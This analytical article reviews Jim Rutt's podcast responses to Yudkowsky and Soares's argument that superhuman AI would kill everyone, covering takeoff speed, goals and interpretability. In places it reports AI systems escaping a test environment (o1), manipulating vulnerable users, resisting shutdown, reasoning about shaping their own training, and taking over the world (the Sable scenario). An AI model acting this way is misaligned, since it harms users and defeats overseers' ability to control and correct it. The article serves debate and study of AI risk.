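# Jim Rutt's assessment of Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for AI doom

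## Who Rutt is and what Yudkowsky argues

Jim Rutt is a retired technology executive, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute (a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems) and the host of a podcast, The Jim Rutt Show. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, and has argued for about two decades that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. The two met in 2009. Rutt has discussed the argument on air several times since, most fully in October 2025, when he interviewed Nate Soares, MIRI's president and Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Rutt takes the danger seriously but disagrees with a fair amount of the case for it.

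### Rutt's background

Rutt made his career in information and network businesses. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page lists The Source and Business Research Corp. among the companies he founded or helped to build. He was the first chief technology officer of Thomson-Reuters and ran Network Solutions, which operated the .com, .net and .org domains until Verisign bought the company in 2000. He then chaired Analog Design Automation, a maker of chip-design software, until its sale in 2004.

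Rutt is not a professional AI researcher, but he has explored the insides of small neural networks, experimented a little with OpenCog (a project to build general AI partly out of symbolic logic), and written a program that drafts movie scripts by sending requests to chatbots. He also has a direct stake in the subject, having become chairman of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) in June 2025. CIMC's *Foundational White Paper* treats consciousness as something to characterize formally, implement and test. In *EP 327*, Rutt described the institute's aim as making a computer wake up, and conceded that if it did this wrong, "we may be accelerating the road to everybody dies." In *EP 334 Worldviews*, released in February 2026, he called himself chairman emeritus and introduced the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, the institute's founder, as its chairman.

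### The terms

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 231*, Rutt divides AI into levels of ability. Narrow AI does work that people used to do, but only in a single domain. For example, a chess program that beats the world champion cannot play checkers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be about as good as humans at almost all the tasks humans can do. Rutt likes Steve Wozniak's test for AGI, which is to put a robot in a random American kitchen and ask it for a cup of coffee. Superintelligence (ASI) would outperform people at every cognitive task, in some cases massively.

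Today's chatbots are hard to place on the ladder. They run on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. In EP 231, Rutt called them "broad AI" because they do many different things with language, but later in the conversation he counted them as narrow. When he talks about the dangers of narrow AI, he usually means everything short of AGI, including ChatGPT.

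Alignment means making an AI pursue the ends its makers intend, or ends that are good for people. Takeoff is the transition from AGI to superintelligence, as AIs design their own successors. A fast takeoff, or "foom," would take hours, days or a few months, and a slow one years or even centuries. Rutt uses the term "Yudkowskian risk" for the danger that a self-improving AI will leave humans far behind and destroy them.

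### Yudkowsky's case

In EP 231, Rutt read out a passage in which Yudkowsky says the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." Yudkowsky adds that he means this is the obvious outcome, not a remote chance. His argument has six premises, and the support given here for each comes mainly from what Soares told Rutt about the book.

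1. People can build superhuman AI. By intelligence Soares means the property that separates humans from mice, and nothing in that idea makes the human level a ceiling. Humans have no special mental module that chimpanzees lack, on his account. They are a little better at a lot of things, and that margin was enough to put them on the moon. He also sees huge room for improvement in present methods, since training a modern AI takes as much electricity as a small city and "training" a human takes about as much as a large light bulb. The premise carries no date. Soares's best guess in October 2025 was that LLMs alone would fall short and that some new architectural idea had to come first, which might happen within the year or might take eighteen.

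2. Developers grow modern AI instead of designing it. In ordinary software a programmer can trace a fault to a line of code. With an LLM, the part that people write and understand is a training program, which runs through trillions of numbers and adjusts them for each piece of data. After perhaps a year of this the result is a machine that talks, and nobody can read off from the numbers why it talks as it does. Soares's example is Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot that professed love for a New York Times reporter and tried to break up the reporter's marriage. There was no faulty line to fix. Soares knew of no later paper that explained the episode in detail, although he reckoned Sydney at perhaps a hundredth the size of current models.

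3. Capable systems come to pursue goals. Rutt picked out a sentence from the book's third chapter as the key claim: "Wanting is an effective strategy for doing." Soares uses "wanting" the way one might say that a submarine swims. He is describing behavior, and leaves open whether the machine has anything like human desire. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, "wanted" to keep its queen in the sense that it fiercely defended the piece unless it could trade it for something better. Hard tasks demand this kind of steering around obstacles, so training for success at hard tasks tends to produce it. The book's illustration is o1, a model that OpenAI trained on many math problems and then tested on computer security. In one test the server that o1 had to break into had never started up. The model found a way out of the test environment that the programmers had not known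 about, and started the server with a command to hand over the data. That is good evidence of persistence. It is weaker evidence of a goal of the machine's own, because o1 was still after the data its testers had sent it to get.

4. The goals will not be the ones the developers intended. Here the argument leans on evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans for one thing, passing on their genes, and humans ended up caring about proxies for it, such as sex and tasty food. The proxies worked well enough in the ancestral environment. Then people invented birth control and Oreos. In the same way, an AI that developers train to drive passengers around might acquire a taste for certain turns or certain speeds, which gets passengers home while the system is fairly dumb and leads somewhere else once it is much smarter. Soares separates this from the old story of the genie who takes a wish too literally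 and cures cancer by killing everyone. His genie understands the wish perfectly well and does something else. The core of the alignment problem, for him, is how to point a mind at anything at all, before anyone argues about where to point it or who gets to do the pointing. A related problem is corrigibility, or building an AI that lets people correct it and switch it off. By default a smart enough system would resist, since it cannot achieve its current objective once it is off. Soares himself calls the comparison with natural selection a loose analogy, and a good deal of weight rests on it.

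5. Such a system could overpower humanity. A nuclear weapon never tries to make itself more explosive, whereas an AI could design stronger weapons of its own, besides thinking faster than people and copying itself. In the 2000s Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which an AI masters protein folding, uses it to make tiny biological manipulators, builds better tools with those and ends up independent of human supply chains. Soares presents this as a lower bound and not as a forecast. He compares it to someone in 1800 working out from the physics of black powder that explosives would one day be at least ten times stronger, which was true and fell far short of nuclear weapons. Critics at the time, he says, singled out protein folding as the step that even a superintelligence could not manage, and the AlphaFold programs now predict how proteins fold. The other steps remain untested. No malice comes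 into it: in a separate interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." Nor does he think the danger depends on a fast takeoff, which would only make it harder to deal with.

6. There is no second try. Scientists often believe a wrong answer until reality beats it out of them, and in most fields they survive the correction. With alignment, Soares told Rutt, people could easily accept a false solution and would need to "die once" to find out. This is the premise that turns an ordinary engineering difficulty into a reason to stop.

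Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build superintelligence and that governments should agree on an international treaty to ban the race toward it. They and Rutt all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, though Yudkowsky and Soares considered it a severe understatement. Their conclusion that everyone dies depends on every premise in their argument, so a critic can block it by refuting just one. Lesser conclusions can still hold, since an AI too weak to overpower humanity, for instance, could still do enormous damage.

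### The 2009 meeting and the six weeks

Rutt first heard of the danger in "maybe 2005," as he recalled in EP 231, and was unsure whether anyone needed to work on it. His closer involvement began in February 2009, when Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI (still called the Singularity Institute), gave a talk at the Santa Fe Institute that he remembers as a real eye opener. About two months later, Rutt was sitting on the floor of the organization's group house in San Jose, talking with Salamon, Yudkowsky and a few others, when the economist Robin Hanson joined them.

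They argued about foom, with Rutt on the side of a fast takeoff. He also told them about his past as a phone hacker in the 1970s. He had some technical skill, but his real talent was pretending to be someone else and talking people into things they were not supposed to do, which he found remarkably easy. He said a smart enough computer could do the same, and would not need to break into systems itself if it could get humans to do it instead. Rutt noted in 2025 that this line of attack also appears in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

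Rutt likes to tell a story from that day about Yudkowsky's optimism. As Rutt remembers it, Yudkowsky said he could solve alignment, mathematically and provably, with six weeks alone in his room. Rutt told the story twice in the interview with Soares, the second time to support the hope that an AI well short of superintelligence might solve the problem. Soares asked whether anyone had ever given Yudkowsky the six weeks. Rutt did not know, because he had been there only for the day. Soares then said that he had not been present and could not vouch for the remark, and that a lot of people had misinterpreted Yudkowsky in the past.

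If the memory is accurate, Yudkowsky went in sixteen years from thinking the problem was nearly solved to calling for a worldwide ban. But the memory is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed in 2009. It is one man's recollection of a single conversation, long after the event, and he could easily have come to remember a half-joking boast about peace and quiet as a forecast.

### Where Rutt has discussed the argument

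Rutt's views come mostly from five conversations.

- **March 2023.** The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181* records a talk with the philosopher Forrest Landry on March 14, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Landry holds that aligning an AGI is impossible in principle, partly because of Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It implies that no general procedure can examine an arbitrary program and decide whether its behavior has a given property, such as being safe. Rutt's main contribution is to question whether an LLM has any agency at all.
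- **April 2023.** Rutt and Landry spoke again 17 days later, and The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 183 Forrest Landry Part 2* (2023) came out on April 4. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183* Rutt gives Yudkowskian risk its name and sets it apart from the other dangers he sees in AI. Landry, though gloomier than Rutt, worries less about a sudden takeover than about machines slowly displacing people over hundreds of years.
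- **June 2023.** Rutt was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Large language models, deep peace, and the meaning crisis* (2023), where Spencer Greenberg interviewed him. By then his list had grown to six risks, with "Yudkowsky risk" first.
- **Spring 2024.** The podcaster Vance Crowe interviewed Rutt for EP 231. Rutt mentions that Elon Musk had released the Grok model to the public "a few days ago," which dates the recording to the second half of March, and The Jim Rutt Show had reached EP 237 by May 2. This is where he gives his own estimates of when AGI might arrive.
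- **October 2025.** The Jim Rutt Show released the interview with Soares on October 15. In it Rutt goes through the book's argument step by step with one of its authors and gives his opinion of the proposed ban.

Rutt's 2026 episodes have mostly covered other subjects, in a series on how his guests see the world. But in January he touched on relations between humans and superintelligence with Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher and friend. Rutt answered questions about his own life and beliefs in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 332 Worldviews* (2026).

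Yudkowsky speaks in none of the five conversations, so Rutt responds to his argument as he hears it from Soares, as he remembers it, and through Landry, whose pessimism is rather different. The transcripts contain errors, such as "Yakowskian" for "Yudkowskian" in EP 183, but Rutt's role matters more when interpreting what he says. As a host he prides himself on pushing back and asking hard questions, so an objection he puts to Soares may be a test of the argument more than a settled belief. He speaks most plainly for himself as a guest, with Greenberg and Crowe, and in the last part of EP 327, when he stops asking questions and tells Soares what he thinks of the treaty.

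## How likely Rutt thinks catastrophe is, and how fast AI could take off

Rutt tells the story of Yudkowskian risk in much the same way each time. Someone builds an AI 1.1 times as smart as the smartest human and asks it to design a smarter successor, which does the same. In the worst case he described to Clearer Thinking in spring 2023, the latest AI is a million times smarter than anyone alive after six hours, and it turns the world into a paperclip factory and kills all the humans. The machine is a billion times smarter after six hours in *Forrest Landry Part 2*, a Jim Rutt Show episode from the same spring. In the October 2025 interview *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Rutt remembered a version from the late 2000s in which AGI arrives at ten in the morning and the game is over by six.

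The multiples are for effect. Nobody has a scale on which one mind is 1.1 times as smart as another, and the story would work equally well if it ended with a million or a billion. The important part is the loop in which each AI builds a better one.

The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which people tell an AI to run a paperclip factory as well as it can, and it uses up the whole Earth, humans included. In *Vance Crowe Interviews Jim Rutt on AI Risk*, a March 2024 episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt credits Yudkowsky with inventing it. That is doubtful, because people usually cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described a paperclip-making superintelligence in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky moved in the same small circle, so the idea may have come up in conversation before either wrote it down.

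### What the paperclips leave out

Soares worries that an AI would understand a request and ignore it, because nobody knows how to make a mind care even about something as simple as producing a lot of diamonds. He told Rutt that he would love to have the problem in that version of the paperclip story, where the AI makes paperclips because somebody asked for them and a more careful request might have prevented the disaster. If Soares is right, nobody could build a true paperclip maximizer on purpose.

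Rutt does not think better orders would help either, but his reason differs from Soares's. Crowe asked him whether Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to hurt a human or let one come to harm, would be enough. Rutt called that the first-grader level of solution. He argued that a program is a pattern in computer memory, which hackers change all the time. A superintelligence would be far better at this than any hacker, so it would rewrite the rule. This reason is weaker than Soares's, because an AI that really cared about not hurting people would have no motive to rewrite the rule. It would do so only if it already wanted something else, and Soares is trying to explain why it would want something else.

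Unlike the paperclip story, Soares's argument does not depend on a fast self-improvement loop, so disproving foom would not refute most of it. He thinks even AIs that could never redesign themselves would eventually be able to wipe people out. In the book's own scenario, an AI called Sable takes over the world before it has improved itself into a full superintelligence.

Landry blurred the same distinction in his reply to the six-hour version, calling it both the foom hypothesis and "instrumental convergence risk." Either could hold without the other, because foom is a claim about speed, while instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.

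### Probability

People in AI often express this worry as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to calculate it. Rutt gave no figure of his own to Greenberg, Crowe or Soares, and no later one appears to be on record.

In 2023, Rutt told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that the risk of a fast takeoff that kills everyone was "not zero," but that there was "zero risk of that coming from the LLM directly." "Not zero" could mean anything from one in a billion to nine in ten. The claim about LLMs is strong, and how much it covers depends on what he meant by "directly." He did think the danger was real enough for the US government to mount a major effort and fund independent research on it.

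A year later, on The Jim Rutt Show, he told Crowe it had become obvious to him that some future computers will be to humans roughly what humans are to ants, though he did not say when. He said people could be in "a hell of a lot of trouble" if AI fooms before they have done a lot of safety research, and that he had never seen a convincing story about how humanity would get through a foom. He wanted public money for people working on the problem, such as Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, but said they did not really have an answer yet.

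In these remarks, Rutt treats superintelligence as more or less certain in the long run and a foom as something nobody yet knows how to survive. He does not say how likely a foom is, or how often a slow takeoff would end in disaster, so nobody can work out a p(doom) for him.

Rutt's signature on the 2023 extinction-risk statement doesn't show how likely he thinks catastrophe is. He brought up his signature twice with Soares, the second time to make sure listeners knew how seriously he took the issue, whatever objections he went on to raise. But the statement calls for making the risk a global priority without giving odds. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50, because even a 1 percent chance of everybody dying would justify a very large effort.

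Rutt had a chance to name a figure when Soares recalled other people's estimates: something like 2 percent from lab leaders, 10 to 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Soares thought all of these were low, and compared the people giving them to a contractor on a first bridge project who sees no reason it should run late. Even so, he said, anyone would shut down a bridge with a 25 percent chance of collapsing. Rutt answered that they would probably put the builder in jail. He plainly agrees that a 25 percent risk would be outrageous, but he did not say whether he thinks the risk is 25 percent.

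### When AGI might arrive

Rutt has been more willing to give dates. In 2023 he said on Clearer Thinking that the consensus put the dangerous kind of AGI perhaps 20 years away, although some people thought LLMs could bring that down to five. He agreed with Greenberg that 20 years is not very long. By March 2024 some people were saying three to five years. Rutt told Crowe that he had his doubts and that his own number would be "in the 10 to 20 range," which means AGI between 2034 and 2044. The 2023 figure was his report of what other people thought, so the two figures don't show that his own forecast got shorter.

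He held to it even though his friend Ben Goertzel, who knows the field well, disagreed. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, recorded in November 2023, Goertzel gave 60-40 odds of AGI within five years, up from 50-50 the last time they had talked. Rutt joked that he had better spend all his money.

Rutt's range now looks late compared with some expert opinion. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed (2026), who interviewed him in June 2026. That would be several years before Rutt's earliest date for AGI. Rutt's estimate is best read as his view in early 2024, before he changed his mind about what LLMs can do in science. He did not give Soares a new date in 2025.

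### How fast the takeoff could be

In the 2009 argument at the group house, Rutt drew on cognitive science to defend foom. Humans, as he put it to Soares, are "amazingly stupid." They can hold about four to seven things in working memory, misremember constantly, and struggle to add three-digit numbers in their heads. It seemed utterly obvious to him that a machine built on roughly the human plan but without these defects could be far more capable.

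That is a good argument that there is plenty of room above the human level, but it is little help in estimating how long AI would take to get there. Rutt more or less granted this when he added that the question is how hard the engineering is. Soares called that half the question and said the other half is whether AIs can do the engineering themselves, and how smart they have to be before they can. He suggested that they might start by doing AI research badly but in enormous volume, producing slightly better AIs that need less volume to make the next advance. He thinks progress will probably cross some unknown threshold and then go very fast, but he would not rule out AIs killing people well before then.

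The chain Rutt described to Crowe goes from 1.1 to 1.3, 2, 5, 100 and 1,000 times human intelligence in five steps. A foom would require those steps to be short, but Rutt didn't say how long each would take. As an illustration, the whole chain would take five hours at an hour a step, about two years at five months a step, and 25 years at five years a step.

Equal steps may be unrealistic, since a smarter designer ought to work faster. Suppose the time for each step shrinks in proportion to the designer's intelligence and the first step takes a year. The chain then takes about 2.6 years instead of five, and the first two steps take up 70 percent of that time. So the speed of the takeoff depends mainly on how long an AI barely smarter than people needs to build something better. With present methods that takes far longer than an hour, because a new model needs a training run, and Soares talks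 of such runs lasting a year. A foom in an afternoon would need a different kind of AI that can improve without waiting for a training run.

Sable's takeover lasts two years, which Soares called very slow. Rutt called it "a pretty damn fast takeoff," given that humans needed five thousand years to get from farming to the moon. The true figure is closer to ten thousand years or more, which strengthens his point. Yet by the definition Rutt gave Crowe, a takeoff that lasts years is slow. The two men don't really disagree, because Soares is comparing the two years with an intelligence explosion and Rutt is comparing them with human history.

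Rutt had also told Landry, on The Jim Rutt Show, that the difference between 20 minutes and 10,000 years hardly matters on galactic timescales, though it does matter tactically. For the people involved, the tactical difference is nearly all that matters, because a two-year takeoff would give them some chance to notice that something was wrong and argue about what to do, while a five-hour takeoff would give them none.

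Some of the fastest forecasts have already failed. The interviewer in *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario* once expected a foom that ended human control less than a year after an AI could reasonably be said to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough for people to take it for a human. After a few years of living with such AIs, the interviewer concedes that this was wrong. This is evidence that good conversation doesn't trigger a foom. It is weaker evidence against Rutt's chain, which starts only when an AI is better than people at designing AI.

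### Whether LLMs can get there

Rutt does not believe LLMs will start that chain by themselves. "I ain't too scared of one of them things," he told Soares, and he ranked them among the less dangerous designs for an AI. They are feed-forward networks, meaning that signals pass from input to output with almost no looping back. They stop learning once training is over, so any long-term memory has to be stored in other software. They also work by brute force, and he reckoned that even a low-end AGI built this way would take gigawatts of power and unbelievable amounts of money and data.

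In 2023, Rutt had told Clearer Thinking that each new GPT model was about eight times as big as the last and perhaps two to two and a half times as capable. These were guesses, since OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, but if they are roughly right, a model a hundred times as capable as GPT-4 would have to be between about 35,000 and a million times as big. Rutt argued that nobody can keep multiplying by eight for long without turning the Earth into a computer. This calculation assumes, however, that developers do nothing except make their models bigger.

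Soares replied that they had already found something else to do. A reasoning model writes out its intermediate steps and reads them back before it answers. Each pass through the network still runs one way, but the system now loops, which greatly weakens the feed-forward objection. Soares also complained that people who reason from the architecture keep predicting limits that do not hold. One such prediction was that an LLM would never play chess above a rating of 1,000, roughly the level of a weak amateur, but GPT-4 did. Rutt's point about learning is harder to answer, because reasoning in one conversation, however long, does not change the model used in the next.

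Rutt's experience supports the complaint about predictions. In the November 2023 conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel argued that LLMs hold a gigantic library of surface patterns and cannot take a series of surprising steps in a row, as original science requires. He said a planet with eight billion of them would never produce an Einstein. Rutt agreed that they could not write scientific papers, and said that as feed-forward networks they "of course" had no deep judgment.

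Then in August 2025 he noticed a jump in the two best models he was using, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. With him as supervisor, they could reason about scientific topics like a mid-tier PhD student. He told Soares that LLMs had not been close to this before. So within two years he had seen them do well at something he had expected their design to prevent. He remained a skeptic and would still make a "pretty good bet" against them, but he would not stake everything on it.

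Rutt is more worried about the possibility of a much more efficient design. In 2015 or 2016, he and Goertzel made a rough estimate of the computing power needed for a symbolic AI along the lines of OpenCog. They figured that if people could find a way to grow such a system instead of writing it by hand, it might run at human level on about a thousand ordinary processor cores, using less than a megawatt. Rutt compared this with the gigawatts for an LLM, which is not quite fair because the smaller figure is for running a finished mind and the larger one is for creating it. Nobody has built the symbolic system, so the estimate is untested. But if it is even roughly right, a shortage of computing power would not hold back superintelligence for long once somebody found the design.

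Rutt made his main concession when he told Soares that he had asked himself, the night before the interview, how he might be wrong and had found what he called a keyhole. The people who created transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, were not trying to make something that could write software or reason about scientific theory, but transformers turned out to do both. One more step up in science would take them from the level of a student to that of a supervisor, by which he meant an assistant professor at the University of Missouri and not a star at Stanford. An AI that could do original science at that level and also write code might discover a better architecture, possibly the thousand-core kind. Soares said this was close to his own main prediction, in which LLMs might stumble on an improvement clumsily and at great expense, and the improved system would find the next one. He could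 not rule out the whole process happening within a year or two.

The concession makes "zero risk of that coming from the LLM directly" less reassuring, because an LLM that never becomes dangerous itself could still design a system that does. It also makes a fast takeoff possible again. Companies have built enormous data centers because LLMs are so inefficient, and a design that needed a tiny fraction of the computing power could run on those existing machines. Soares imagined a million Einstein-level geniuses running in parallel at 10,000 times human speed. If the more efficient design also eliminated long training runs, the steps in Rutt's chain could become very short.

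Events since then have made Rutt's route to a fast takeoff look more plausible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in 2026 that the company's models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities" and are developing faster than people can anticipate. Altman has a commercial interest in these models, but Irving also forecasts superintelligence within two to three years. Neither was describing an LLM that had already found a fundamentally better architecture, which Rutt's route requires.

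## Which steps of the argument Rutt accepts and which he disputes

Rutt accepts more of Yudkowsky's argument than his manner as an interviewer suggests. He agrees that people can build machines far smarter than themselves, and that such a machine could defeat them. Most of his objections concern the steps in between, in which a system nobody understands acquires its own goals and nobody corrects it in time.

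### What he grants

Rutt expects machines to surpass humans by a wide margin because he thinks humans barely qualify as intelligent. On The Jim Rutt Show in March 2023, he told Landry that humans are, to a first approximation, the stupidest possible general intelligence. He reasoned that evolution tries things at random, so the first species to reach general intelligence probably didn't get far past the minimum. People reading a 280-page technical book can hold only a little of it in working memory at a time, so they come away with a rough sense of it. He argued that a mind that could hold the whole book at once could draw every possible inference from it.

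The evolutionary argument is the better of the two. LLMs can already take in a whole book at once but still make mistakes about its contents, so a bigger memory is not enough.

He also agrees that a superintelligence would get around fixed rules such as Asimov's laws, and that it could get its way by manipulating people. The second belief comes from his days as a phone hacker. An AI that can persuade people can get them to act for it, which answers the objection to Yudkowsky that an AI confined to a data center can't act in the physical world.

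An experiment with a small model gives this some support. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained an LLM on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use or theft, and some gullible users rewarded it for encouraging those urges. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background and encourage their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Other LLMs played the users, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tactics would work on real people. But the model had already been through safety training, and nobody had told it to manipulate anyone.

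Rutt barely disputes the premise that an AI would end up with the wrong goals. When Soares described how humans came to chase proxies for reproduction, Rutt offered sex and pornography as an example. He complained that Soares was too kind to humans, who have at various times thought fascism and the Crusades were good ideas. But he added that this might help Soares's case, since it shows that even fairly weak minds can get locked into very strange beliefs.

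### Opacity

Rutt accepts that developers grow LLMs instead of designing them, but he told Soares that Soares might be overstating how opaque the results are, because researchers had learned a lot since GPT-2. As evidence, he cited a January 2025 Anthropic paper, "Targeted Manipulation and Deception," which he said had begun to identify features inside a model related to manipulation and instrumental reasoning.

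The closest match to that title is the experiment by Williams and colleagues, which does not fit his description. It came out in November 2024, its authors' listed affiliations include UC Berkeley and the University of Washington but not Anthropic, and it mainly studies how a model behaves after training. Rutt may have confused it with separate work that Anthropic published in 2024, which located features for things like deception inside one of its models. His general point still stands, but the paper he named supports it poorly. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and toxic language often rated their manipulative models no worse than before training, which is closer to Soares's side of the argument.

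Soares replied with the example of Golden Gate Claude. Researchers had found the pattern inside Anthropic's model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge and strengthened it, so the model kept mentioning the bridge. Soares thought this showed only shallow understanding. LLMs can tell jokes, some of them good, but nobody can write a program by hand that does the same. He guessed that researchers understand twice as much as they once did but that there is ten times as much to understand, so the share they understand has fallen from one part in a hundred to two parts in a thousand.

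Rutt then suggested that MIRI define a "Soares threshold," the level of insight into a model that would make MIRI at least a little less concerned. This was a good suggestion because, without a threshold, each advance in the field can look like either a breakthrough or a triviality. Soares came close to naming one when he asked for a detailed explanation of why the Sydney chatbot behaved as it did.

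Research since the interview has mostly strengthened Rutt's position. Many researchers had given up on interpreting individual neurons, the small units inside a network, because each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In work for an Anthropic fellowship, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model toward the word "John." They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters,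 though he calls this a working hypothesis.

Soares's point about size also has some support. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or piece of a word to keep its predictions almost the same. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

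Knowing what the parts do is also far from knowing what the whole system will do. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted toward work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Lindsey considers this urgent partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar shift a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

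Soares's claim that nobody can look inside a model and say why it acts as it does is therefore too strong now. Investigating that question is now part of an ordinary job at Anthropic. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that developers can't inspect a model and confirm that it is safe, which is still true.

### Wanting

In his first conversation with Landry, Rutt already doubted that an LLM can want anything. A GPT model, he said, is "a pure reactor" that responds to each prompt in a single pass. He added that integrated information theory, which tries to measure consciousness, gives a feed-forward network a score of zero. He concluded that the idea of GPT-6 rising up and turning bad might be nonsensical.

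Landry set consciousness aside as irrelevant to safety, and Rutt agreed that agency was what mattered. Landry then argued that a system's purpose can come from outside. A child who is told early on that he is the kind of person who loves math may spend his life winning competitions, and he has agency even though somebody else planted the idea. In the same way, an instruction to make paperclips could shape everything a feed-forward system does afterward.

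Rutt still couldn't see why such a system would try to preserve itself or grow. Landry agreed that it wouldn't try, but said it didn't have to, because the first living cells had no wish to reproduce and those that happened to do so still left descendants. Rutt restated the argument with an example in which most of 10,000 early AGIs in 2050 might have no tendency to expand, but the few that did would dominate by 2100. He suggested that people could agree to forbid self-modification and any growth that humans did not direct. But when Landry asked about all the ways today's systems influence the design of future ones, Rutt conceded that nobody could eliminate them, "especially not in the capitalist economy."

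That is a real concession, but it concerns a slow process that works through markets and armies, while Yudkowsky's premise is about what training does to a single system. Rutt also said in that conversation that he believed "the instrumental convergence argument is true," but he immediately explained this as a belief that there will be a fast takeoff at some point. The remark is therefore weak evidence of whether he thinks AIs will seek power.

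Rutt put the objection differently to Soares. He said that Claude, which he calls a bucket of bolts when he chats with it privately, really consists of statistical relationships between strings of words. He suggested that a model that lies or resists being switched off may only be echoing what people have written over the last 3,500 years. On this view, LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that produce roughly what an average human would have said.

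Soares answered with the example of a sentence in the training text where a doctor reports giving a patient one milliliter of epinephrine and then records the result. The doctor can finish the sentence by looking at the patient, but an AI predicting the next word can't, so it needs to know what epinephrine is and whether a milliliter is a lot. Predicting text can therefore take more knowledge than writing it, and a perfect predictor of everything humans have written would be vastly smarter than any human.

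The epinephrine example is a good answer to the claim that LLMs can never exceed the human average. It does not show that LLMs want anything, because a system could know all about epinephrine and have no goals. To argue that AIs want things, Soares uses "want" in a behavioral sense, in which Deep Blue "wants" to keep its queen. Programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, so we know it has no desires. Rutt asked whether "goal-oriented" would be a clearer term. Soares said it wasn't terrible but might suggest a single overriding goal, and he expects AIs to be a tangled mess.

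Once the two men have agreed on that sense, the parrot objection is much weaker, because an AI that resists shutdown in imitation of characters in novels is still resisting shutdown. The origin of the behavior matters mainly for predicting how persistent it will be, since an imitation might stop once the situation no longer resembled anything in the books.

In October 2025 Soares used task length as a rough measure of persistence. He said that ChatGPT could do a pretty good job on a task that takes a person thirty minutes but not on one that takes thirty hours, and he tied this closely to its lack of consistent wanting. Agents have improved a lot since then, and the best now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some plan, act, check the results and change strategy when an approach fails, sometimes over thousands of calls to other software. That is very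 much what Soares meant by wanting, although these agents are pursuing goals that their users gave them.

Another piece of evidence is harder to explain as imitation of old books. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a Chinese model occasionally reasons about how its present actions will affect the training of future models. Højmark and Newman had not tried to elicit this, and the tests where it happened never mentioned training. Their best guess is that it came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for results, rather than from imitation. The goals GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting were ones it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

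Rutt's objection is now stronger against the claim that AIs will have goals of their own than against the claim that they will pursue goals at all. He asked Soares why people shouldn't give AIs goals, as they do with self-driving cars, and make them useful servants. Soares answered with his comparison between training and natural selection. Rutt didn't dispute the comparison, but then asked whether the AI's inner goals would matter.

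### Orchestration

Companies rarely deploy an LLM by itself. They put it inside other software, which sends it messages, receives its answers and may consult a second model. Rutt calls this orchestration and thinks it is advancing faster than either the chips or the LLMs. He knows people building such systems for customer service, audits and security. He argued that the goals will mostly be in this outer software, in ordinary code that people can read. If so, the LLM's own goals might not matter much.

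Soares expects this to be true only while the models are weak. Startups once sold chatbots they had trained for particular jobs, and then GPT-4 did all those jobs better. He described an AI agent as a model plus about three lines of code that give it a goal and keep reminding it. He said developers want agents to take more initiative because nobody will cure aging with today's LLMs and "a bunch of bureaucracy." Rutt saw some merit in this, but replied that corporate work has a structure of its own and that only a very smart AI could come up with a better one, "which someday we'll have."

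That last remark is most of what Soares needs for his argument, which is about the smart AI that comes later. Rutt may well be right that the outer software will remain important for the next few years. In Latent Space's *How Anthropic ships the #1 LLM in the World safely*, two guests discussing the engineering of Anthropic's Claude platform talk about separating a model's "brain" from an agent's "hands."

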